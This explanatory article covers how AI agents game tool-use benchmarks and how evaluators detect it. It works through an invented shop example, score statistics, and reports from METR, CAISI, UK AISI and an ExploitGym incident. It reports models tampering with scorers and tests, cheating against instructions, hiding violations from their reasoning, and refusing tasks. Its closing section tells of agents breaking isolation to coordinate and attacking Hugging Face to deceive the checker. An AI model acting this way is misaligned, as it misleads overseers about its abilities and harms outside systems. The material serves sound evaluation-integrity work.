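# Preventing AI agents from gaming benchmarks through weak checkers and memorised tool behaviour

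## How agents are tested with tools, and how a test can be gamed

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools and reading what they return. A tool is a function the model can call, for example to run a search, change a database record or execute a shell command. A tool-use benchmark is a standard test made up of tasks, the tools needed to do them, and a rule for deciding whether the agent succeeded. Developers use the scores to measure progress, rank models and decide what to deploy (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*).

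A score is useful for those purposes only if agents earn it by doing the work. Gaming means getting a benchmark score without the ability or work it is meant to measure. This can happen because the rule for success passes attempts that should fail, because the agent has seen the answer, or because the agent has learned how one benchmark's tools always behave.

### A simulated shop

Take an invented online shop, similar to the retail tests that Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, include in their benchmark for customer-service agents. One language model plays the customer, and the agent under test answers. The model playing the customer receives this task text:

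> You are Dana Ruiz, customer C-52. You ordered the same desk lamp twice by mistake. You want the later order cancelled and the earlier one kept. You do not remember the order numbers.

The agent never sees that text. It receives the shop's rules (cancel only orders that have not shipped, and only after the customer confirms) and the tool signatures. A tool signature gives a tool's name, its arguments and the format of a call:

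```
list_orders(customer_id)
    Returns the number, item, date and status of each order
    a customer has placed.

cancel_order(order_id, reason)
    Cancels an order that has not shipped, and refunds it.
    reason must be "mistake" or "no longer needed".
```

The harness is the software that runs the agent, its tools and the scoring. It first loads the shop's database with the same starting records for every agent, then gives the model its instructions. If the model outputs a message, the harness passes it to the simulated customer. If the model outputs a tool call, the harness runs the function against the database and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the customer ends the conversation or the run hits a limit. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a test built on business customer records, sets the limit at 30 turns or 1,200 seconds. A careful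 harness does not silently correct the agent's errors. Thinkingbox, the simulated business environment described in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), returns failed tool calls to the agent unchanged and hides the expected final database from both the agent and the simulated user.

The record of a run is its transcript. After Dana's opening request, a successful one might look like this:

| Step | What the agent did | What came back |
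|---|---|---|
| 1 | Called `list_orders("C-52")` | 1182, desk lamp, 3 March, not shipped; 1187, desk lamp, 4 March, not shipped |
| 2 | Asked Dana to confirm that order 1187 should go | Dana agreed |
| 3 | Called `cancel_order("1187", "mistake")` | Error: request timed out, nothing changed, try again |
| 4 | Called `cancel_order("1187", "mistake")` | Order 1187 cancelled, refund issued |
| 5 | Told Dana about the cancellation and the refund | Dana ended the conversation |

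Now the checker takes over. This is the program or model that decides whether the agent did the task (many papers call it a grader, verifier or evaluator). Suppose it asks whether order 1187 has the status "cancelled", whether order 1182 is unchanged, and whether the agent mentioned the refund. All the answers are yes, so the verdict is a pass. Banerjee and colleagues combine their checks in this strict way. Each check gives 1 or 0, and the result for the task is the product

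Y = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ,

so a single failed check brings the result to 0. The benchmark score is the share of tasks with Y = 1.

### What a checker can read

The easiest evidence to collect is what the agent says. A program can search the last message for "cancelled", or a second language model can judge whether the reply was adequate. For some requirements, such as explaining the refund, the agent's words are the only evidence. But they only establish what the agent claimed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that may write that it has booked the flight, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

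A checker can also inspect the tool calls. It can require a call to `cancel_order` with the number 1187, forbid any call that carries another customer's number, or require that the lookup come before the cancellation. But a logged call may have had no effect, as at step 3, where the agent made the right call and nothing happened. Banerjee and colleagues therefore count a required action only if the call executed successfully, but count a forbidden call against the agent even if the tool rejected it. A checker that prescribes the path too closely can reject valid solutions, because agents often find routes that the designers did not foresee. Anthropic therefore recommends that developers usually grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took.

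A test can also check the state left in the database, which is closest to what Dana cares about. This check has to cover more than the record that should change. Banerjee and colleagues show a run in which an agent charged a customer twice for a $15.50 purchase. The run passed the checks on the agent's reply, its actions and their order. Only the state check caught the error, because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155.

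Comparing two databases fairly is difficult in practice, and even a fair comparison misses some failures. If the agent had cancelled order 1187 without asking Dana first, the final database would be identical. If order 1187 had already shipped, the shop's rules would forbid the cancellation, so the correct final database would be the starting one, and an agent that did nothing would pass the state check. To catch that agent, the checker needs to examine its calls, to see whether it looked up the order, or its words, to see whether it explained the refusal.

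Most benchmarks mix these kinds of evidence. Barres and colleagues grade each task by criteria chosen from a list of five: a database check, assertions about final status, a check that the agent communicated certain information, a match against expected actions, and plain-language statements about the conversation. Their telecom tasks use only the status assertions.

The verdict can also depend on whether fixed rules or a language model checks the run. Fixed rules give the same verdict every time but can reject a correct run that differs in form from the expected one. A language model tolerates variation but may give different verdicts on the same run. For their own benchmark, Vaghasiya and colleagues propose that fixed rules verify the facts first, and that a model then judges only matters such as the quality of the communication and cannot overturn a failed rule.

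### Scoring without solving the task

Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST. Their *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. This doesn't require bad intent. An agent that mistakenly believes it cancelled an order distorts the score as much as one that lies about it. NIST's *Background* to the same investigation uses the evaluator's intent as the standard, whether or not the agent broke a stated rule or understood that its solution was unwelcome.

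**Exploiting the checker.** If the shop's checker reads only the agent's last message, an agent can pass by reporting a cancellation it never made. The fix is to check the order's status instead of relying on the agent's claim. If the checker looks only at order 1187, an agent that cancels both lamps will pass, and the fix is to check order 1182 too. Hamin and Edelman call this category "grader gaming". A more common name is reward hacking, which covers exploiting a flaw in the checker or the task, in training or in testing. The name comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding high scores and so strengthens whatever behaviour produces them, intended or not.

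An agent with only two shop tools has few ways to game a test. NIST points out that an agent that can run code or use the internet has many more. If an agent has a shell on the machine that holds the scoring files, and permission to change them, it can change how it is scored. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends protecting those files and adding scoring checks hidden from the agent.

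An agent can pass a test by finding the answer instead of working it out. Dana has forgotten her order numbers, so much of the task is working out which order she means. The benchmark's designers have recorded the answer, order 1187. If they publish it, a later model may be trained on it, or an agent with web access might find it during the test. It might also be in the test files, in a configuration file or the leftovers of an earlier run. In each case the agent can go straight to the right order and leave the database correct, so even a very strict check of the final state will pass it. A missing lookup in the transcript would be a clue, but an agent can make the lookup and ignore the result.

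Designers can restrict internet access, delete leftover files, start every run from a clean environment and share solutions only on request. A leak into training data is harder to repair because it happens before the test begins.

**Memorised tool behaviour.** Suppose the realistic-looking timeout at step 3 happens in every run, because the shop's programmer made `cancel_order` time out on its first call and work on its second. A model trained on thousands of these runs can learn to send the call twice regardless of what the error says. Its transcript would be identical to the one above, and a reader would credit it with recovering sensibly from a failure.

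If the error at step 3 is changed to "this order has shipped and cannot be cancelled", an agent that reads the message stops and tells Dana. The agent with the habit calls the tool again and may announce a refund, because those steps usually followed an error in its experience.

An agent working with a real system needs to read the errors it receives, because they can call for different responses. Walmart's *Cancel order lines*, the documentation for an order cancellation interface, lists several. One means that the order was not found, so repeating the call is unlikely to help. Another comes with a request to wait for a specified time before retrying. For an internal server error, the advice is to retry, then contact support if the problem persists.

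Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, distinguish between a model that has learned what its tools mean, from their descriptions and results, and one that reproduces patterns tied to particular tool names and call formats. A model trained on recorded runs by a stronger model may do either, and both can produce the same score on the original benchmark. At each step, the agent's next call can depend on its instructions, the task, the tool signatures and the results so far. If the test uses the same signatures as training, the model can produce the right call without consulting them. Gu and colleagues are concerned with names and formats, but the same reasoning applies to a tool that always fails in the same way.

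This kind of gaming is unusual because the agent in the shop did cancel the right order, so even a perfect checker would pass it. The error is in assuming that its score applies to other shops, which is safe only if the score stays about the same under changes that should make no difference.

### Repeatable tests and learnable tests

A model can memorise anything that stays the same in every run, and benchmarks keep a great deal the same. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes existing tool-use tests as mostly clean, with stable tool descriptions and deterministic execution (the same call in the same situation always gives the same result). When developers collect training runs in the environments later used for the test, the model is fully exposed to those environments before it is tested.

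Designers still have good reasons to want repeatability. Banerjee and colleagues froze their tasks and settings before comparing models, so that every system faced the same workload and the same checker. Repeatable tools also help to locate the cause of a difference. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any variation between runs has to come from the model. Models do vary, and Anthropic's guide calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. If the shop also fails at random, with different failures for each agent, it becomes hard to tell a weak agent from an unlucky one.

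Even a static benchmark changes when people correct mistakes in it. Sierra, the company behind the τ-Bench family, has incorporated many community fixes into the original airline, retail and telecom tasks. Scores from before and after these fixes are not strictly comparable, which is one more reason to control every other source of change.

A random seed partly resolves this conflict. A seed is a number that a program uses to generate a series of random-looking choices, and the same seed always produces the same series. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one seed to set both the starting data and the tool failures of a run. In Dana's shop, seed 7 might produce a timeout on the first cancellation, seed 8 no failure at all, and seed 9 an order that has already shipped. The agent cannot count on any of these, but a researcher can replay each run exactly and give every model the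 same seeds. Li and colleagues want agents to inspect their environment instead of relying on "hard-coded heuristics".

That works only for the parts of the test that the seed varies. If `cancel_order` keeps its name and format under every seed, an agent can still memorise them, and a small published set of seeds could become training material. Designers therefore still have to trade repeatability against unpredictability, but they can choose which parts of the shop to keep fixed.

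There are three kinds of countermeasure. Stricter checking means fixing the checker and the test environment so that the agent passes only if its actions have the right effects, and cannot reach the answer or the scoring files. Transcript review means searching the records of runs for signs of gaming, such as a looked-up solution or a cancellation that the agent reported but never made. Perturbation means changing the tools' names, formats, failures or results to see whether the agent still performs well.

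## When a score shows that the task was solved

Suppose two agents each pass 70% of the tasks in Dana's shop. One reads the tool descriptions and the errors, and the other has memorised how this shop's tools behave. The score doesn't show which method an agent used, and running more of the same tasks would only measure the pass rate more precisely. Gu and colleagues therefore call scores alone "not identifiable evidence" of an ability that would carry over to other tools. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data of the kind available would determine its value.

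The problem is easiest to see in robotics. LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions. For *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a small control model that cannot read. Instead of the text of each instruction, it receives only the instruction's position in the benchmark's fixed public list. It still scored between 98.8% and 100% on three of LIBERO's four parts, within one percentage point of the best published results. The shortcut did not work on another benchmark, RoboCasa, where the same design scored 18.8% against a best result of 79.2%.

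Jiang and colleagues conclude that a score is evidence of an ability only if every system that reaches it has the ability. They also caution that a known shortcut weakens the evidence for every high scorer but doesn't show that any particular one used it. For example, someone can pass a written driving test by memorising the answer key, but plenty of people who pass are good drivers.

Low scores are ambiguous too, because the task may be broken rather than hard. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) points out that a leaderboard can show that no recorded agent passed a task, but not why.

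Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, put the requirement in terms of the whole test. A score supports a claim about an ability only if the tools, the available information and the scoring rule together make that ability necessary for success. They measure the damage done by a shortcut as

G = S(exploit) − S(intended),

the score obtained through the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. The second number is usually missing. To get it, a researcher has to change the test so that the shortcut stops working and everything else stays the same.

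### The argument from invariance

This is the reasoning behind most of the experiments that change an agent's tools:

1. The change leaves the task and its difficulty intact.
2. An agent that solves the task relies only on things the change has preserved, so its expected score stays the same.
3. This agent's score falls by more than chance would explain.
4. So on some tasks the agent relied on something that the change removed.

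In Dana's shop, a designer could rename `cancel_order` to `void_purchase` and keep its description, which leaves the right course of action unchanged. The designer could instead replace the timeout at step 3 with a message that the order has shipped. This changes the right course of action, and the checker has to test for a different final database, but the task should be about as hard for an agent that reads the message.

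*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) sets out rules for altering logic puzzles. The altered puzzle should look much like the original, be solvable by the same principle, be roughly as difficult, and have a different answer. The last rule matters when an agent may have memorised the original answer, because that answer is wrong for the altered puzzle.

A researcher can use this argument to infer a shortcut from a drop in score. To infer real ability from a steady score, the researcher must also assume that the shortcut would have failed under the change. Both this assumption and the first premise on the list are often doubtful.

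### Drops with other causes

The best-documented dispute over a drop in scores concerns school mathematics. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 word problems from the GSM8K benchmark and generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. Scores fell across 25 models, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of those models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. The drop was statistically significant for only 8. The new numbers also tended to be larger than the old ones, which makes the arithmetic harder. Once they allowed for this, the drop was no longer significant for 4 of the 8. For two models they found no explanation except patterns learnt from training data. These results do not support the blanket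 conclusion, but they also do not prove that the models without a significant drop had no drop at all, since 100 original questions leave a margin of error of several points.

A second part of the original study added a supposedly irrelevant clause to each question, and GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this with newly written clauses, because the original ones were never released. Many of the new clauses were ambiguous. If a question gives a price and adds that the item was on sale last month for €12, a sensible reader may wonder which price to use. A second model judged only 117 of the 945 clauses irrelevant, and on those the drop was between 0 and 2 points, indistinguishable from zero. The sample is small, and two models that judged the clauses often disagreed. Still, the result suggests that adding the clauses had altered the task itself.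 A tool designer could make the same mistake by renaming `cancel_order` to `remove_order`, which might mean deleting the record.

Changing a task can also add a demand unrelated to the ability being tested. When researchers shuffled the alphabet in letter puzzles (if one string changes this way, how should another change?), GPT-4 did badly, and critics took this as a sign that it had only imitated familiar examples. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) noted that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions in a list, which language models did poorly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to find the positions, and its performance rose to about the human level.

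Agent benchmarks have the same problem. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generated new tasks for the airline, retail and telecom tests of τ²-Bench. With GPT-5.2 playing the customer, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell from 82% to 56% on airline tasks, from 87% to 55% on retail and from 94% to 61% on telecom. They suggest that high scores on the old tasks often reflect saturation rather than robust ability. But they had deliberately made the new tasks harder, with vaguer customers and decoy records such as a fully booked flight on the right route. In their comparison, this step alone lowered success by 36–55% relative to simpler versions of the same new tasks. So we can't tell from the drop how much the agents had relied on the old benchmark.

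Researchers have several ways to check whether altering a question made it harder. *Evaluating LLMs' Mathematical and Coding Competency through Ontology-guided Interventions* (2024) counts the reasoning steps in each altered question and tests people on it. These checks help, but testing people would not have revealed the problem with the shuffled alphabet, because people find counting letters easy. It is better to compare the model with a similar one that has not trained on the original test. If the untrained model's score holds steady while the trained model's score falls, added difficulty is a poor explanation for the fall. Gu and colleagues use such models as a control when they rename tools. The control needs a reasonable score on the original test, because a model that starts at 5% has little room to fall.

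To be fair, a task in which a tool returns a false result must also let the agent find contrary evidence before it acts. Otherwise, the agent would fail however well it reasoned.

### Scores that hold up

If a score stays steady after a benchmark is changed, that is evidence only about the part that changed. Jiang and colleagues drew new starting positions for LIBERO and ran each of three published systems 10,000 times. Success rates changed by less than a percentage point. The model that cannot read had already shown that LIBERO has a shortcut, but the new starting positions left the list of instructions unchanged, so they could not reveal whether a system depended on that list.

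The official test for CALVIN, a different robot benchmark, always places the blocks in the same positions, although these vary in training. When Jiang and colleagues drew new positions from the training range, one system's average fell from 4.17 to 3.14 completed tasks out of five. This drop is stronger evidence than most that the official score overstated the system's ability, because the system had trained on positions like the new ones.

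An agent may also have learned every version of the changes. If a designer publishes ten sets of names for the shop's tools, a developer can train on all ten, and the agent will do well on each without reading a description. Jiang and colleagues found that, on a third benchmark, a set of tiny models, one per task, succeeded in 91 of 96 trials after training on demonstrations recorded very close to the test, compared with 92 for a large model with broad training.

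There is no sharp line between learning to handle a family of changes and learning the skill. An agent that handles ten known sets of tool names may have memorised all ten, but if it can handle any names, provided the tool descriptions are accurate, it is hard to say what part of the skill it lacks. The score is better evidence of the skill when the test variants are new to the agent and differ widely.

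### A worked example

Suppose the solver in Dana's shop passes 70% of tasks under every variant of the tools, while the memoriser passes 70% under variants it has seen and 10% under new ones. If a fraction *f* of the changed tasks uses new variants, the memoriser's average pass rate on the changed tasks is 70 − 60*f* percent.

Each agent attempts *n* tasks with the original tools and *n* with changed ones. The measured drop will differ from the true drop by luck, and the standard error gives the typical size of that difference. A task that an agent passes with probability *p* contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 at 70% and 0.09 at 10%. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the drop is

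SE = √((v₁ + v₂) / n),

where v₁ and v₂ are the average variances on the original and the changed tasks. When half the variants are new, v₂ is the average of 0.21 and 0.09, or 0.15. With 20 tasks this gives √(0.36 / 20) = 0.134, or 13.4 points.

| Changed tasks using new variants | Solver's score | Memoriser's score | Memoriser's drop | Standard error, 20 tasks | Standard error, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
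| All | 70% | 10% | 60 points | 12.2 points | 3.9 points |
| Half | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 13.4 points | 4.2 points |
| None | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 14.5 points | 4.6 points |

The solver's true drop is always zero, and the bottom row gives the standard errors. With 20 tasks, luck alone can give the solver an apparent drop or gain of up to about 28 points (1.96 standard errors, the usual 95% range). A researcher who counts only larger drops as real will catch the memoriser most of the time if all the variants are new, but will miss it nearly half the time if only half are. With 200 tasks, the range shrinks to 9 points, and a 30-point drop is well outside it. If none of the variants are new, adding tasks will not help catch the memoriser.

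The 40% score in the middle row is also ambiguous. A third agent that can genuinely solve 40% of the tasks and passes another 30% from memory would score 40% on entirely new variants, the same as the pure memoriser when half the variants are new. The average alone would not distinguish these two agents, but separate scores for each variant would. The memoriser would score 70% on familiar variants and 10% on new ones, while the third agent would score 40% on every variant.

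Controls also reduce precision. If the researcher subtracts the solver's drop from the memoriser's to allow for added difficulty, the result includes the errors in both. In the half-new case, the standard error rises to about 20 points with 20 tasks and 6 with 200. Using the same tasks before and after the change usually lowers the standard error, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

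Running a benchmark more times does not correct for a faulty tool or checker, because the defect is present in every rerun, as Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) note in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a similar problem long before language models existed, because they cannot observe a personality trait directly and have to argue that a questionnaire measures it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or trait it names. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that construct validity matters for language models because users care more about whether a model can do mathematics than about its score on a particular mathematics benchmark.

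In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well benchmark designers make the case that a score shows the task was solved. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences by keyword and screened the 2,189 matches with a language model. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining papers, leaving 445 that introduced or substantially revised a language-model benchmark. Of these, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, though 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. If a benchmark has 20 tasks and its scores are reported without error bars, a reader could easily mistake a lucky result for evidence that the solver took a shortcut.

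These figures describe what papers report, and a benchmark may be valid even if its paper never argues that it is. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and most papers had a single main reviewer. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

A benchmark can be valid for one claim and weak for another, because validity depends on what the score is taken to show. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, contamination aside, but want more justification before anyone treats it as a measure of logical reasoning.

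### Knowing a tool by heart

One might object that memorised tool behaviour is often just competence. A clerk who has used the same order system for ten years no longer reads its menus. If someone renamed the buttons overnight, the clerk would make mistakes, but nobody would conclude the clerk had been cheating. Many real tools stay the same for years, and an agent that has memorised them saves time.

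Whether memorised tool behaviour matters depends on what the score is supposed to show. If Dana's shop wants an agent for its own two tools, it should test the agent on those tools under their real names, with new customers and orders. A drop in the score after renaming the tools would matter little. If a developer uses the score to claim that the agent can handle order systems in general, the memoriser's 70% is misleading, because the same agent may score 10% in the next shop.

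Shao and colleagues describe a case that illustrates the same distinction. A task called for an efficient sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts a list in order. The agent submitted a published optimal design and received full marks, and the transcript showed no sign that it had searched for one itself. The design would satisfy an engineer who needed the network, but the result is no evidence that the agent can discover such designs.

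Even for a single shop, the objection applies only to what the agent has learned about the real tool. An agent that sends every cancellation twice has learned to do so from a simulated tool that always times out once. The shop can skip the test with renamed tools, but it still needs one with different errors.

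## What the transcripts of real evaluations show

Evaluators can find out whether agents game tests in practice by reading transcripts of ordinary runs that were not designed to tempt them into cheating. There is usually too much to read, so evaluators filter the transcripts first, and the filter affects what they find. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations that use 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task (a token is a word or part of a word).

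### METR's two filters

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. The report deals mainly with OpenAI's model o3. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, METR's staff looked for abnormally high scores and read those runs by hand. They found reward hacking in three groups of tasks, so they read every o3 run in those groups. This turned up far more cases, because many attempts at reward hacking had failed and had not produced a high score.

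High scores don't help identify cheating on HCAST, a second set of tasks, because no score can exceed 1 and many tasks are pass or fail. So METR had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read the runs, point out suspicious steps and estimate how likely it was that the agent had cheated on purpose. Both the score filter and the model's review raised many false alarms, so people reviewed the flagged runs.

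METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's HCAST runs and about 30% of its RE-Bench runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 did it in every run. METR suggests the rate was higher on RE-Bench because the agent could read the whole scoring function, but those tasks may also have been harder, and the harness was different.

In one case, o3 was asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scorer had already computed the correct answer in the same process that ran o3's code. The code fetched that answer and interfered with the timing, so it appeared correct and almost instant. A designer could prevent this by running the submission in a separate process from the scorer and timing it from outside.

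METR asked o3 whether one of its reward-hacking plans matched the user's intention, and o3 answered no ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered yes. METR also added different instructions to one task, including an instruction not to cheat, but o3 still planned to reward hack in most of the 20 runs with each wording. METR knows of only one comparable case among the people it paid to attempt its tasks, although they had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

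To see how much the filters missed, METR ran both on a set of RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together they found five real cases. Both caught two, the reading model alone caught another two, and the score filter alone caught one. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two samples by multiplying the sample sizes and dividing by the number of animals that appear in both. Here that gives 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, which would suggest that both filters missed one case. Five cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the method assumes that the filters miss cases independently, but both would probably miss a subtle attempt that failed. METR warns that its counts may be significant underestimates.

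Some runs are hard to classify even after a person has read them. On a programming-contest task, the agent often assumed that the answers were somewhere in its files and wrote code to read them, but there were none. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because it thought the habit probably came from training, but acknowledged that it wasn't clear whether this was cheating.

### CAISI's search of old transcripts

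The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where Hamin and Edelman work, searched transcripts that it had originally collected for other purposes. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, from late 2025, describes how the search worked:

1. Staff write a rubric for each benchmark. It lists known ways to cheat, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore.
2. Three language models read each transcript. They also receive the rubric, the original score and information about the intended solution.
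3. For each suspected case, a model gives its confidence from 1 to 10, a justification, and the numbers of the relevant messages.
4. The tool combines the three verdicts. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5.
5. People check every case in which the cheating appears to have produced a pass.

NIST advises starting with reviewers that flag too much, for example by telling them to flag any internet search, because staff can dismiss false alarms but will miss any type of cheating that the reviewers never flag. When the three models disagree, the cause is often an unclear rule in the rubric. The reviewers became much more reliable once they could compare the agent's solution with the intended one.

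Hamin and Edelman divide the cases into grader gaming and solution contamination, in which the agent gets hold of information that improperly reveals the answer. Hamin and Edelman give these rates, all of them lower bounds:

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Category | Runs passed by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
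| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Read a later version of the code, which contained the fix | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code to pass the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (attacks using known security flaws) | Crashed the server without using the specified flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

The averages don't show how much the models differed. Five models each attempted 498 SWE-bench tasks once. CAISI found five runs that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem, all by o4-mini. That model's rate was therefore 1%, compared with an average of 0.2% across the five models. On Cybench, three of the four cases came from GPT-5 and the other from o3.

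On CVE-Bench, several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that the tasks were the source of the problem. The checker tested for an effect, such as a server that stopped responding, but could not verify that the specified flaw had caused it. The benchmark's developers have since closed several loopholes in a new version, which CAISI is adopting.

Failed attempts to game the benchmarks were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models on CAISI's chart for Cybench tried at least once to guess an answer, and none succeeded. Several models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but the benchmark restores those files before scoring, so the edits had no effect. An evaluator who looked only at scores would have missed all of these attempts.

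CAISI changed its own tests as a result. It now runs coding tests offline and limits internet use in cyber tests to installing software packages and visiting approved sites. It also rewrote its instructions, because some rules were missing and others were too broad. The CVE-Bench prompt had forbidden agents to look up any further information about a flaw, even though CAISI's staff thought it reasonable to download the program's source code. The new prompt permits this but forbids looking up published analyses and attack code. CAISI now also warns agents that an attempt will fail if it produces the right effect without exploiting the specified flaw.

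NIST recommends stating every rule the evaluator will enforce, and no others. The evaluator then has to enforce them, or a model that ignores the rules will outscore one that follows them. Staff can find and discard the offending runs if violations are rare, and a judge model can automatically fail those runs during scoring if violations are common.

NIST also asks evaluators to share transcripts. The SWE-bench project publishes the records behind its leaderboard, so when people discovered that some tasks leaked the fix through the code's version history, others could check how much this had affected past results. The documentation for SWE-bench Verified did not specify whether agents should have internet access, and CAISI learned only from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran the benchmark without it.

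### Attempts in the UK's cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted attempts to cheat whether or not they worked. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) covers tasks in which an agent must hack into a simulated system to find a hidden string. Because the tasks themselves require hacking, AISI defined cheating as an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, and that the agent takes as a shortcut to the goal. AISI used a language model to label each transcript as a whole and the individual actions in it. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that people had already identified.

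All five models attempted to cheat without being prompted to. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports 475 runs per model. If those runs are independent, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 2 percentage points. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is therefore probably real, unless the monitor is more accurate for some models than others, but the gaps between neighbouring models are too small to distinguish from chance.

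Common tactics included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. The rate of attempts did not rise or fall consistently with the models' capability, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods also matter. Despite the high rate, AISI knows of no successful cheating in its published capability results, because its staff review those transcripts by hand.

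AISI then asked the models about these attempts. The models did not consistently admit to them, and described them as wrong less than half the time. In some cases, the models may have genuinely misunderstood the rules.

The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal cheating either. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the violation in 40% of its cheating cases. Opus 4.7, which chooses when to reason in writing, wrote nothing about the action in 87% of cases. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. A year earlier, METR had found o3's reasoning more revealing. In a small pilot with OpenAI, an automated classifier searched 2,752 past queries to o3, and in the cases METR then read by hand, the reasoning closely matched what o3 described in its output.

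Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports on 6,390 transcripts from its safety tests, some of which contained refusals or faulty tool use. Mohl and colleagues recount that, in one part of that review, a model used the submission tool to refuse roughly 30% of its tasks. A checker would record these refusals as failed attempts, although they don't show whether the model could do the work.

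One of AISI's cyber tasks was impossible because staff had accidentally misconfigured it. The agent ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

### ExploitGym and the attack on Hugging Face

The same problem arose on a much larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI tested agents on *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 898 tasks based on real security flaws. In each task, the agent is given a program with a known flaw and must turn that flaw into a working attack. To show that the attack works, the agent submits a flag, a secret string that it should be able to read only by running code without permission.

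An agent might get the flag through a different, easier flaw, so the designers added a second check, in which another AI agent reads the transcript and judges whether the attack used the specified flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 of those runs passed this check. Counting flags alone would have overstated its success by 75%. The other 90 runs still showed an ability to break into software, but not the specific ability the task was meant to measure.

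Wang and colleagues do not have a known solution for every task, which reduces the risk of solutions leaking into training data but means that some tasks may be impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the designers estimate that about 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass and found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Most of them ran an internal research model that OpenAI never intended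 to release, and a small minority ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours, agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task, because the test generated its flags from a default value instead of a secret one. OpenAI had not implemented the second check, so submitting a computed flag would have earned a pass. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed a judge would read their transcripts and reject such a flag, so they set out to learn how the checker worked and how to deceive it.

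This was also the main reason for attacking Hugging Face. METR had an AI agent label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The labelling agent classed 97 as wanting information about the checker or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other runs. Many had both motives. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully.

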